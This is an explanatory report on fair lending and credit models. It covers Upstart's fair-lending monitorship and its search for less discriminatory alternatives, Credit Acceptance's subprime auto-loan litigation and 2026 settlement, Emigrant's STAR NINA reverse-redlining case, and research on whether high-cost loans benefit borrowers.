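Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, the level at which the monitor began a search. The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and settings and focused on two alternatives:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
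| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either alternative would have increased its direct revenue. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have borne the expected losses and might then have moved their money elsewhere.

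The profit estimates probably overstate how much the lender would lose by switching to the alternative. They treat the existing model's predictions as true, so any disagreement between the models counts as an error by the alternative. The monitor also tested a similar pair of models on later loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the other model's on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans.

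The monitor proposed accepting an alternative if its error fell within the range that chance would produce about 68% of the time for the existing model. That range was 10 points either way, so Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not. Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended using the method on future versions instead of adopting Model 2.

According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but refused this one, arguing that it would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference.

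In the three-model example, the number of defaults under model A would typically vary by chance by about 35 from one set of 10,000 loans to another. Model B's 30 extra defaults are within that range, so B would pass a test like the monitor's. But suppose A and B approve 9,500 of the same people. Any difference in defaults must then come from the 500 whom each approves alone. If 85 of A's 500 and 115 of B's default, the gap is still 30, but chance would typically produce a gap of only about 13, so by Upstart's method B is probably worse.

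Upstart's method is better for testing whether a difference is real, but it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business. The monitor's range is also a poor measure of this, because it shrinks as the lender uses more test samples. The monitor calculated that using 15 samples instead of five would cut the range from about 10 points to 5, although Upstart's business needs would be the same. A limit set in dollars would avoid this problem.

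The monitor was right that a lender allowing no loss in performance would rarely adopt an alternative model, however elaborate its search. Developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the company's chosen measure, so most alternatives will do at least slightly worse on it.

Upstart said it had developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing, that could substantially reduce disparities. The monitor did not verify this. Citing the new method's cost, Upstart planned to use it to reduce disparate impact only when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80. It planned to use an older method when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90.

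### What smaller disparities cost

How much accuracy a lender loses by reducing a disparity depends on the model it starts from. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested several models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the ratio compares a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group with other applicants.

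| Model | Accuracy | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Replacing the logistic regression with the debiased model would improve accuracy and reduce the disparity. A lender already using the neural network would lose almost half of that network's accuracy gain over the logistic regression by switching. Another method, reweighting the training data, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.011. Alcarva did not estimate how these losses of accuracy would affect profit, and even a small loss can be expensive if the added errors are on the riskiest loans.

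*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) estimates how fairness constraints affect profit. Equalizing approval rates across groups generally cost more than equalizing them only among people who would repay, and racial gaps generally cost more to close than gender gaps. But the paper assumed 10% interest and a 70% loss on defaulted loans, and every model lost money. A lender that is losing money could improve its results just by lending less, so the estimates are a poor guide to what fairness would cost a profitable lender.

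A requirement to reduce disparities could also discourage lenders from improving their models. Fang and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues (2022), who showed that requiring equal impact can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group, because companies have less reason to invest in accuracy. This is a stronger objection to requiring equal approval rates than to requiring a search for less discriminatory alternatives, because a lender that has to give up at most 3% of its profit keeps most of the benefit of a better model.

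### Whether the gains last

A model that reduced disparities among past applicants may not do so among new ones. Laufer and colleagues tested this on two public datasets. They trained similar models in two ways, by resampling the training data or by changing a random setting, and produced 10,000 models each way. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 of these models, picked the one with the smallest gap in approval rates on a second set of data, and measured its performance on a third.

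On the larger dataset, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap narrowed for every type of model. It fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, which also became slightly more useful. It fell by 1.7 points for logistic regression, but that model became less useful. On the smaller dataset, of German borrowers, the gap did not improve by a statistically significant amount, partly because it was already tiny. The gains can therefore last, but the clear evidence for this comes from predicting incomes rather than loan defaults.

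Even on the larger dataset, the random forest chosen from 100 resampled candidates had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time. A lender searching in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that courts may be wrong to punish the lender for that.

They also warn that a claimant can almost always build a model that looks better on existing records. For example, the model could approve everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, plus an equal share of each group among later applicants. It would be perfectly accurate on the first set of people and show no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for deciding on anyone else. They argue that a court should instead ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and be wary if it is far more complex than the lender's model.

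Lenders also object that a search could go on forever. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) found a way to identify alternatives by mathematical optimization when the model is linear, as a scorecard is, according to Laufer and colleagues. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that a lender may be able to find the least discriminatory model when the models are this simple. For other models, Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the best alternative can be computationally infeasible, but that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find one close to it. *Statistical Guarantees* offers a way to estimate the benefit of further searching, so that a lender can show when it has searched enough.

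### Separate cutoffs for lower-income areas

A lender can also keep its model and change the cutoff for some applicants. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *One threshold doesn't fit all*, used credit-bureau data to test separate cutoffs for low- and moderate-income neighborhoods. With a single cutoff, people who would repay were less likely to qualify if they lived in these neighborhoods. A more lenient cutoff there could close this gap, at a cost to lenders that was smaller than the gains from switching to machine learning.

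A separate cutoff based on neighborhood income is easier to defend than one based on race, because neighborhood income is not a protected characteristic. A lender would lose that defense if it chose the neighborhoods for their racial makeup. The method is imprecise, because it helps well-off applicants in poor areas and does nothing for poor applicants in rich ones.

The more lenient cutoff also approves more people who will default, as the Philadelphia Fed acknowledges in its explanation of the research. Suppose the lender in the three-model example approves 100 more applicants with a 27% risk of default. Of these, 73 repay their loans and 27 default, and the lender loses $2,300 on the group. The lender can recover its loss elsewhere, but the 27 borrowers who default may end up worse off than if it had rejected them.

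This risk depends on which alternative a lender chooses. Upstart's monitor found that Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the existing model did. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer good payers but missed more defaulters, which the monitor counted as another reason not to recommend it.

Upstart instead proposed a special purpose credit program that would use applicants' census tracts to offer disadvantaged applicants lower interest rates. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it. The CFPB's 2026 restrictions would now rule out a for-profit program that only reduced rates.

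### Whether the search is itself disparate treatment

A lender has to know or estimate applicants' race to measure a racial disparity. Many lenders therefore separate the people who build a model from those who test it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that builders could be instructed to change a model without seeing the test results that showed the problem. Another company let builders use a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited the number of uses because it feared that with 150 attempts they could infer applicants' race.

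The argument against using race in the search is that the lender would be choosing a model because of the race of the applicants it will approve. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. If the CFPB is right that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, a lender cannot defend a search by saying the Act required it.

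The reply is that the finished model does not use race and applies the same rule to everyone. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also distinguished discarding a test's results from designing the test, and said that an employer may consider beforehand how to make a test fair to people of all races. Comparing credit models before using any of them is closer to designing a test, because no one who has already qualified loses a loan.

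That argument is strongest when the lender trains its candidates without racial data and uses race only to compare them. One engineer's legal department approved a search on that basis. Adversarial debiasing is legally riskier, because racial data influence the model's weights during training, though some lenders have used similar methods. Black and colleagues believe that lenders overestimate the legal risk, but courts have not settled the question for credit models.

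### Why a lender would still search

Lenders searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly because of federal examiners. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that "we wouldn't even do this review" without the legal risk, and that the institution worried more about examinations than lawsuits. Now that federal agencies have stopped looking for disparate impact, many lenders will probably search less.

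Mortgage lenders and lenders in states that enforce their own disparate-impact laws still have good reason to keep searching for less discriminatory alternatives. Other lenders could face disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if courts reject the CFPB's interpretation of it.

A search can also recover its cost by finding a model that is both fairer and more accurate, as it did for the random forests, or by showing that the current model misjudges the risk of a whole group of customers. But it also creates evidence. If the lender in the example found model B and kept A to save $27,000, a claimant who obtained the records could cite B as a less discriminatory alternative. A personal-loan company in a state with no disparate-impact law may decide that it is safer not to search.

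## Loans that pay the lender when the borrower is expected to default

Some lenders use a model to forecast how much they will collect from a borrower, rather than whether she will repay. If the forecast exceeds what the loan costs them, they can profit from lending to someone who will probably default.

Most lenders to low-score applicants depend on the borrower repaying. The online lender that offered $5,000 to the applicant with a score of 590 expected her to repay, as she presumably did, and it stood to lose money if she stopped paying after a year. The borrower's success matters much less to a lender that recovers more from a defaulted loan than it spent in total.

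### How a failed car loan can be profitable

Suppose a dealer sells a car to a customer with a low credit score, who borrows $10,000 over four years at 24%. She owes 48 payments of $326, or about $15,650 in all. A finance company buys the contract from the dealer for $6,500. It predicts that it will collect 60% of what she owes, or $9,390, which is less than she borrowed. If funding the loan and collecting the payments cost another $1,500, the company expects a profit of $1,390.

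The company would forecast $9,390 both for a buyer who was certain to pay that amount and then lose her car and for one with a 60% chance of paying everything and a 40% chance of paying nothing. People who default usually pay something first, so a forecast this low implies that most of these buyers will default. If defaulted loans bring in an average of $7,000, including the sale of the cars, only about 28% of the buyers would repay in full.

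The company's actual profit depends on when the buyer stops paying:

| Outcome | Company collects | Profit | Buyer still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays in full | $15,650 | $7,650 | $0 |
| Defaults after 20 months; car sells for $2,000 | $8,520 | $520 | $4,940 |
| Defaults after 12 months; car sells for $2,500 | $6,410 | −$1,590 | $5,810 |

In the second case, the company has already made money when it sells the car, and anything it then gets from the buyer is extra profit. She has paid $6,520, has no car and owes almost half of what she borrowed. But the company would have earned far more if she had repaid, so it has no reason to want her to default.

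### Credit Acceptance's score

Credit Acceptance, a Michigan company, is one of the largest subprime car lenders in the United States. It takes over contracts that dealers make with their customers. In its motion to dismiss a lawsuit over these loans, Credit Acceptance (2023) describes a "Score" that estimates how much it will collect on a contract from all sources, based on past collections on similar contracts. The company uses the score to set its payment to the dealer, not to decide whether to approve the buyer or on what terms. Some dealers get a single payment, while others get an advance and may later receive a share of what the company collects.

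At the end of 2025, Credit Acceptance expected to collect 67.2% of what borrowers owed on the loans it took on that year. The amount owed includes interest, so this does not mean that the company expected to lose a third of its money. Canceled loans also lower the figure, and borrowers who pay off their loans early avoid some of the interest.

The more serious allegation is that Credit Acceptance made loans on which it did not expect to recover even the principal. Early payoffs cannot explain such an expectation, since a borrower who pays off a loan early returns all of the principal. The CFPB and New York's attorney general sued the company in January 2023. According to their complaint, it forecast that it would collect less than the amount financed on about 39% of its loans nationwide and 25% of those in New York. The median borrower had a credit score of 546 and earned $35,000 a year before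 tax.

Michigan Public (2023) reported that the suit alleged the company made money by repossessing cars, reselling them and pursuing the original buyers for the balance. American Banker's *CFPB lawsuit seen as warning shot to subprime auto lenders* reports that the company had repossessed more than 25% of the cars it financed nationally and 44% of those in New York.

Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) describes one alleged case, in which a mother of two who earned $950 a month got a loan with payments of $260. Credit Acceptance collected $8,400 from her, and her car was repossessed twice. She appears to be the buyer the company calls Ms. B in its motion. Ms. B's contract required 51 payments totaling $13,301, so if they are the same person, the company collected about 63% of what she owed.

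### The dispute over hidden charges

The plaintiffs also argued that the gap between what a buyer borrowed and what Credit Acceptance paid the dealer was a hidden finance charge. They put it at $2,678 in Ms. B's case. By their reasoning, the $10,000 loan in the example would carry a hidden charge of $3,500 and a true interest rate of about 52% instead of 24%.

They argued that dealers recovered the discount by raising the price of the car, so the buyer paid for her own risk twice, through the interest rate and the price.

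Credit Acceptance replied that the buyer and dealer had agreed on the contract price, and that the complaint did not compare that price with any actual cash sale. A dealer that sells a contract at a discount may be absorbing a cost of doing business. The company also pointed out that relabeling part of the price as interest would not change anyone's monthly payment.

This last point is true, but buyers use the interest rate to compare loans, so a misleading rate could still hurt them. The company's point about cash sales is stronger, because if cash customers paid the same price, the discount came out of the dealer's profit and the dealer did not charge the buyer extra for credit.

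### Unfair, deceptive and abusive practices

These claims came under consumer-protection law, not discrimination law. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, and many state laws have similar bans. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. It is abusive if, for example, the company takes unreasonable advantage of consumers' failure to understand a product's risks or of their inability to protect their own interests.

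A borrower harmed by such a practice does not have to belong to a protected group or show that the lender treated anyone else better. The CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact therefore does not affect these claims. But neither the 2010 Act nor most of these state laws define exactly when a loan is too likely to fail.

For some loans, Congress requires lenders to consider whether the borrower can repay. Since 2014, most mortgage lenders have had to determine, using verified information, that the borrower has a reasonable ability to repay. They may not count the equity in the home that secures the loan. This rule does not cover home-equity lines of credit. Credit card issuers must consider whether an applicant can make the required payments.

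Federal law imposes no general duty on lenders to check whether borrowers can repay car loans, personal loans or payday loans. In 2017 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have required this check for payday loans and some other high-cost loans, but it revoked the requirement in 2020.

Credit Acceptance argued that Congress had deliberately left out car loans and that a court should not add them through a general ban on abusive practices. This is a reasonable argument against imposing a detailed underwriting rule. It does not show that every unaffordable car loan is lawful, because the ban would add very little if it covered only what other statutes already prohibited.

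### What the borrower could have known

Credit Acceptance also argued that its contracts clearly stated the payments and the risk of repossession, and that borrowers were the best judges of what they could afford. It said it verified borrowers' income and limited payments to a share of that income. If a risk of nonpayment could make a loan abusive, the company wrote, "consumer finance would cease to exist". It added that millions of people with poor credit would be unable to buy the cars they needed to get to work.

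Borrowers know more than a lender about their rent, families and job security, but they don't know how often similar loans fail. A buyer may think she can manage $326 a month without knowing that most people with the same kind of contract will default. The company's model was built to estimate outcomes across many such contracts.

The score is an average for similar contracts, so a low score does not prove that a particular buyer will default. Some of these buyers will repay and keep a car they could not otherwise have bought. Still, the average would help someone decide whether to take that risk.

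If Credit Acceptance Corporation's loans resemble the example, the company would earn most from borrowers who repaid. In that case, the complaint's description of the lending model as "indifferent" to whether people could repay is more accurate than "designed to fail", the phrase used in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Files Amicus Brief Supporting CFPB Enforcement Action against Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2023).

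### The 2026 settlement

No court decided which side was right. The CFPB withdrew from the case in April 2025, while Credit Acceptance's motion to dismiss was pending, according to Auto Remarketing's *CFPB withdraws from lawsuit against Credit Acceptance*. On September 17, 2026, the company reached a settlement with 40 states and Washington, D.C., that also ended the New York case. The company denied wrongdoing.

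The Minnesota Attorney General's *Credit Acceptance Corporation to pay $75 million, forgive $630 million* (2026) describes the state's suit as a consumer-protection case. The state alleged that Credit Acceptance financed loans it "knew or should have known" buyers could not afford, as well as expensive add-on products, such as service contracts, that buyers did not know they were purchasing.

Credit Acceptance agreed to forgive $634 million of debt, pay $60 million in restitution, and pay the states about $15 million. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Settlement with Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2026), $388 million of the debt relief is for people whose cars have been repossessed, and $246 million is for people who still have their cars and can now keep them.

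More than 55,000 borrowers will share the $634 million, an average of at most about $11,500 each. The relief is probably worth much more to them than it costs the company, which loses only what it would otherwise have collected. The company's shares were down 2.7% on the afternoon of the announcement, though investors may already have expected a settlement.

The changes to future lending may matter more. The company must warn buyers about the risk of default and tell them what the car is worth. For seven years, it must cap the price of cars sold to certain buyers at 109% of their retail book value. Since 2019, it had capped prices at 115% of the highest book value for a car in the best condition, according to an analysis on JD Supra. It must also take steps to stop dealers from charging buyers more for a car because of their poor credit.

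For certain high-risk loans, the company must forgive 95% of the debt if the borrower defaults within 12 or 18 months, and it may not sue for the remaining 5%. In the example, the buyer who defaulted after 12 months still owed $5,810 once the company had sold her car, and the company needed to collect $1,590 of that to break even. If the 95% relief applied to her remaining debt, she would owe about $290, and the company would lose money on the loan.

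This gives the company a reason to avoid loans that are likely to fail quickly. It would not help the buyer who defaulted after 20 months, even though the company had already profited from her loan. The settlement makes some of these loans unprofitable but does not ban them.

Massachusetts had earlier settled with the company for $27.2 million, also under consumer-protection law. According to State AG Report's *Subprime Auto Lender Settles Allegations of Unfair and Deceptive Practices*, the state alleged that the company made loans it knew borrowers could not repay, and that hidden charges pushed some of the loans above the state's 21% interest cap.

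### Emigrant's loans to homeowners

Credit Acceptance prefers its borrowers to repay, but a lender can design a loan that earns more if the borrower defaults. From 1999 to 2008, Emigrant, a New York bank, offered a refinancing loan called STAR NINA, in which NINA stood for "no income, no asset". According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Jean Robert Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortg. Co., Inc* (2025), Emigrant did not check borrowers' income or assets. It required a credit score below 600 and home equity of around 50%. If a payment was 30 days overdue, the interest rate rose to 18%.

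Other lenders also made loans without checking income, but usually to people with very high credit scores whose income was hard to document, whereas Emigrant required a low score. A state banking report found that Emigrant seemed concerned only with whether there was enough equity to cover missed payments, default costs and legal fees in a foreclosure.

Felipe Howell, a retired man in Queens, owned a house worth $430,000 and owed $6,000 on it. In February 2008 he borrowed $200,750 from Emigrant at 10.375%. He could not afford the monthly payments of $1,818, and his first missed payment triggered the 18% rate. Emigrant obtained a foreclosure judgment in March 2009. It bought the house that August for $1,000, and Howell received nothing from the sale.

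A year's interest on his loan was about $36,000 at 18%, compared with about $21,000 at the original rate. If the house had held its value, it would have covered the principal and about six years of unpaid interest at 18%. As long as the collateral covered the debt, Emigrant could earn more from a default than from a borrower who paid on time. The court concluded that Emigrant made the loans "because it was likely the borrowers would default".

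A 2010 law generally forbids mortgages of this kind. It requires lenders to determine that the borrower can repay, and they may not count home equity as evidence of that ability.

### The evidence of targeting

Eight Black homeowners sued Emigrant under the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and New York City law. Because they claimed reverse redlining, they had to prove that the loans were bad and that Emigrant had either targeted borrowers by race or made loans that had a disparate impact.

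STAR NINA loans made up 23% of Emigrant's refinancing loans in areas where no more than 10% of residents were Black or Latino, and as much as 45% in areas where more than 80% were. A separate analysis found that the loans became more common as the share of Black and Latino residents in a neighborhood rose, even after accounting for credit scores and other factors.

From 2005 to 2008, Emigrant spent about $103,000, or 76% of its advertising budget, on four newspapers with mainly Black or Hispanic readers. After the program ended, its newspaper spending fell to $200. In a 2006 email, the bank's vice chairman gave a "[v]ery simple answer" to why Black borrowers paid more. That year, STAR NINA loans made up 70% of the bank's loans to Black borrowers and 48% of its loans to white borrowers.

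Judge Park, who dissented on appeal, wrote that most STAR NINA borrowers were white and that all of them got the same penalty rate. He added that the plaintiffs had found the loans through brokers they chose themselves and did not claim to have seen the advertisements.

These facts weaken the link between the advertising and the plaintiffs' own loans, but they do not rule out a racial disparity. A lender with mostly white borrowers can still sell its worst loans disproportionately to Black borrowers.

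### The verdict and the appeal

In 2016, a jury found that the program discriminated on the basis of race and awarded $950,000. The trial judge ordered a new trial on damages because it was unclear how the jury had arrived at that figure. In 2019, a second jury awarded a total of $722,044 to the four plaintiffs who had lost their homes and $1 each to the four still in foreclosure proceedings. The appeals court upheld the judgment by two votes to one in February 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, which left the ruling in place but did not endorse it.

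The judges disagreed about what the jury needed to be told about disparate impact. The trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the loans had a "substantial adverse impact" on Black or Hispanic borrowers. Park objected that this instruction did not require them to compare the effect on different groups, so they could have found Emigrant liable because the loans hurt Black borrowers, even if they hurt white borrowers just as much. Since the jury did not say which theory of discrimination it had accepted, Park thought this error required a new trial.

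The majority answered that the instructions as a whole made the comparison clear, because the judge had described the claim as one about loans made "disproportionately" in Black and Hispanic communities. Park has the better argument about the disputed sentence, which leaves out the comparison that makes an impact disparate. But both sides knew the case was about a racial disparity, and the jury had heard weeks of evidence on it.

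The majority also rejected Emigrant's request for a stricter instruction on causation, which would have told the jury that the bank was not responsible for disparities it had not created. The majority held that the ordinary requirement, that the bank's lending practices had caused the disparity, was enough. It cited an earlier case in which it had found a disparate impact even though the disparity arose from existing social and economic differences between groups.

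The decision does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Emigrant had not raised that question, and Park noted that the court had never decided it.

The judges also disagreed about whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. Both federal statutes set a two-year deadline, and some plaintiffs sued long after it had passed. The majority excused the delay because each borrower had seen only their own loan and could not have known about the wider pattern. Jean Robert Saint-Jean began to suspect discrimination at foreclosure court in 2009, when he noticed that the other people with Emigrant cases were also people of color. Park replied that not knowing about a claim does not excuse missing the deadline, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that they investigated diligently.

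### Why approval rates miss reverse redlining

Redlining is a lender's refusal to lend in certain neighborhoods, while reverse redlining is targeting those neighborhoods with loans on unfair terms. Reverse redlining requires both the targeting and the unfair terms, so advertising affordable mortgages in a Black neighborhood does not qualify. Neither does selling a predatory loan equally to everyone, although that may break consumer-protection law.

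The two practices can also be connected. If banks have long refused to lend in an area, its residents have fewer alternatives when a lender with worse terms arrives.

The usual measures of discrimination can therefore make harmful lending look like favorable treatment. Suppose a lender makes STAR NINA-style loans to 15% of Black homeowners in a city and 5% of white homeowners. The ratio of these rates is 3.0, which would suggest that the lender favors Black homeowners if the loans were good for them. An auditor would have to examine the loan terms and compare how many people in each group lost their homes.

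### When a model that ignores race could be liable

Suppose the lender chose those homeowners using a model trained to predict profit, rather than by race. The model predicted the most profit from owners with high equity, low incomes and low credit scores, because such owners often defaulted. More Black than white owners fit this description, partly because of past differences in income and access to credit. The lender sends the owners who fit it offers with an 18% default rate.

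Disparate treatment would be hard to prove. Race must have played some part in the lender's conduct, though it need not be the only reason. Knowing about a racial disparity is not the same as intending it. The case would be stronger if staff had targeted advertising at Black neighborhoods, or had kept the program because of the race of the people it reached.

A disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act would have a good chance under the Second Circuit's approach, even though the lender did not create the differences in wealth and income. The lender would then need a business justification. Creditworthiness, the most widely accepted one, would not help it much, since its model picks people partly because they are unlikely to repay. A claimant could also propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as checking incomes or dropping the penalty rate.

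If the loans were for cars, the federal disparate-impact claim would be open to dispute. Assuming the terms are unfair in each case, the main possibilities are:

| How the lender finds borrowers | Home loans | Car loans |
|---|---|---|
| Staff target a racial group | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| A model without race selects one group disproportionately | Disparate impact | Disputed federal claim; disparate impact under some state laws |
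| A model selects all groups equally | Ability-to-repay and consumer-protection law | Consumer-protection law |

The laws in the last row can also apply to the first two rows. They may be a car-loan borrower's best option if she cannot prove intent and her state does not recognize disparate impact.

A lender could try to protect itself by predicting only profit and never estimating how many borrowers will default. It would then have no records like Credit Acceptance's scores, which helped the states argue that the company knew its loans were unaffordable. But the states also alleged that the company should have known, and a lender that can predict its profit on a loan usually has the data to estimate the risk of default. Because Credit Acceptance settled, no court has decided whether not estimating that risk would be a defense.

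## Whether borrowers are better off with the loan

Researchers have tried to measure whether loans to low-score applicants help borrowers overall, and they disagree. Some people borrow to keep a job and come out ahead, while others end up with more debt and a worse credit record. Most of these loans are legal and the borrowers asked for them, but neither fact shows whether the loans help.

### The argument that a willing borrower gains

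If the applicant with a credit score of 590 chooses to borrow $5,000 at 30%, she presumably expects to be better off with the loan than without it. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. Karlan and Zinman (2008) set it out in *Expanding Credit Access* before testing it.

Suppose a borrower needs the loan to repair the car she drives to work. If she repays it, she will be $4,000 better off than without it, after paying interest. If she defaults, she will be $6,000 worse off. With a 15% risk of default, her expected gain is 85% of $4,000 minus 15% of $6,000, or $2,500. She gains on average as long as her risk of default is below 40%.

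The borrower does not need to know her risk exactly. If she thinks it is 5% and it is really 15%, she is too optimistic but still right to borrow. If it is really 45%, the same optimism leads her to accept a loan that will cost her $500 on average.

The argument therefore holds only if she knows roughly what the loan costs and how likely she is to repay it, and has noticed any cheaper option. It also covers only her own gains and losses, although the loan may also harm other people.

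### What borrowers know about the cost

Many borrowers do not know the terms of their loans. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied Kutchova, a 15-day loan with a 10% fee that people in Malawi take out on their phones. Only 29% of borrowers knew the exact fee, about half knew when the loan was due, and fewer than half knew there was a late fee.

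Borrowers could not have learned the true cost from the published terms, which listed a late fee of 2.5%. The lender actually charged 12.5%, and then another 10% after a further 15 days. Borrowers repaid only 38% of the loans in full and on time. In about a fifth of the other cases, the borrower had the money in her phone account when the loan came due, and the lender took it within a day, along with the late fee. These borrowers could have avoided the fee by paying a little earlier.

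Brailovskaya and colleagues gave a random group of customers in Malawi a 15-minute automated phone lesson on the loan's costs and risks. Those customers learned more about the terms, but the share who borrowed rose by 1.9 percentage points and the share who defaulted at least once rose by 1.6 points. The lesson quoted the published late fee because the researchers did not yet know the real one. They contrast the rise in borrowing with Bertrand and Morse (2011), who found that information about payday loans reduced demand for them. One possible reason for the difference is that people in Malawi had few cheaper places to borrow.

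### How well borrowers predict their own behavior

A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower must usually repay in a single payment within a few weeks. Inexperienced payday borrowers in the United States underestimate how much they will borrow in future, according to Allcott and colleagues (2021). In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) found that people applying for phone loans in Nigeria overestimated their future borrowing. On average, applicants put their chance of borrowing from the lender in the next 30 days at 62%, but only 42% borrowed.

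In both countries, people with more experience made smaller errors. Someone who takes six payday loans a year has much more chance to learn from her mistakes than someone who finances a car every six years.

People in these studies predicted their borrowing, not whether they would default. The two are related for payday loans, because a borrower who can't afford the single large payment may take out another loan to cover it. But the results do not show how accurately the applicant with a score of 590 would estimate her risk of defaulting on a three-year loan.

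### Other options and other people

Some borrowers take an expensive loan when they have a cheaper option, but many would otherwise have to buy less or go without. In Malawi, 24% of borrowers said they had the money available when they last took out a loan but found the loan easier to get at. Another 48% had no money coming soon. The lender sometimes ran short of funds and turned borrowers away. About half of those people cut back on what they had planned to buy or did not buy it at all, about a quarter borrowed elsewhere, and 15% used savings.

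A loan can also affect people who never agreed to it. The Nigerian borrowers relied less on friends and family, who presumably kept some money they would otherwise have lent. But when a payday loan causes someone to fall behind on a credit card, the card company bears part of the cost. Melzer (2018) found that access to payday loans increased the use of food stamps, which taxpayers fund.

### Credit that borrowers did not ask for

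*More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) uses Federal Reserve data covering more than 70% of the US credit card market. About 12% of cards get a higher limit each year. Banks initiate about 80% of these increases without a request from the customer, using algorithms that track how customers spend and borrow. For borrowers with scores below 600, the average limit is initially $700 and rises to $2,700 after five years.

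Each quarter, banks raise the limits of almost 4% of customers who carry debt from month to month, compared with 2% of those who pay in full. The two groups are equally likely to ask for an increase and get it. Customers whose debt is between 30% and 70% of their limit are the most likely to get an increase they didn't ask for. Carrying that much debt raises the chance about as much as a credit score 60 points higher.

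Within about six months of a credit limit increase, customers' debt has typically risen by 30% of the added credit, or $300 for a $1,000 increase. This happens even to people who were well below their old limit. The higher limit may not have caused all of the extra debt, because banks may raise limits when they expect a customer to borrow more.

A higher credit limit can only help someone with good self-control, who can leave the extra credit unused until an emergency, but someone who struggles with self-control may be better off without the temptation. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) models a population with both types of people. It estimates that banning limit increases for people who carry debt would benefit consumers as much as a 1.1% rise in their consumption would. People with self-control problems would gain, and the rest would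 lose slightly. The estimate depends on the assumption that people who carry card debt are more likely to have such problems.

The UK bans credit limit increases for customers in persistent debt. Canada requires the customer's consent, and EU countries were due to require it in 2026. In the model, a consent rule works well only if people know they have a problem with self-control. US lenders must give a reason for cutting a limit but face few restrictions on raising one. Bord and colleagues cite Fulford and Stavins (2025), who found that the ability-to-pay rule for credit cards rarely stops an increase.

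### Why borrowers and non-borrowers are hard to compare

People who take out high-cost loans are often in worse financial shape a year later than people who do not. But many of them were in trouble before they borrowed, so this comparison can make the loans look more harmful than they are. Comparing approved applicants with rejected ones can have the opposite bias, because lenders pick the applicants who seem most likely to cope. If the approved applicants do better, the loan may have helped them, or the lender may have chosen people who would have done better anyway.

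A lender can solve this problem by approving some borderline applicants at random. The approved and rejected groups will then be alike on average, apart from the loan. Researchers can also compare applicants just above and just below a lender's minimum score, as Khoei did with the cutoffs for automated approval.

Both methods usually need an adjustment, because some people who pass the cutoff don't get a loan and some who fail it borrow elsewhere. Suppose passing the cutoff raises the chance of getting a loan by 45 percentage points and the chance of later missing a payment by 14 points. Only 45 in every 100 applicants get a loan because they pass the cutoff, so the loan raises their chance of missing a payment by 14 divided by 0.45, or about 31 points.

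These methods measure the effect only on borderline applicants, not on a lender's safest or riskiest customers. But borderline applicants are the people who gain or lose access when a lender slightly improves its model or lowers its cutoff.

### Rejected applicants in South Africa

In late 2004, Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that thought its staff were too cautious. Loan officers identified 787 first-time applicants they had rejected but did not consider hopeless. A computer then randomly selected 325 of them for approval. The officers approved only about half of these, so the researchers compared all 325 with the other 462. The effect on people who got loans is roughly double the differences reported here.

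The standard loan lasted four months and cost 200% a year. The median loan was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income. Six to 12 months later, interviewers who had not been told about the experiment surveyed 626 of the households.

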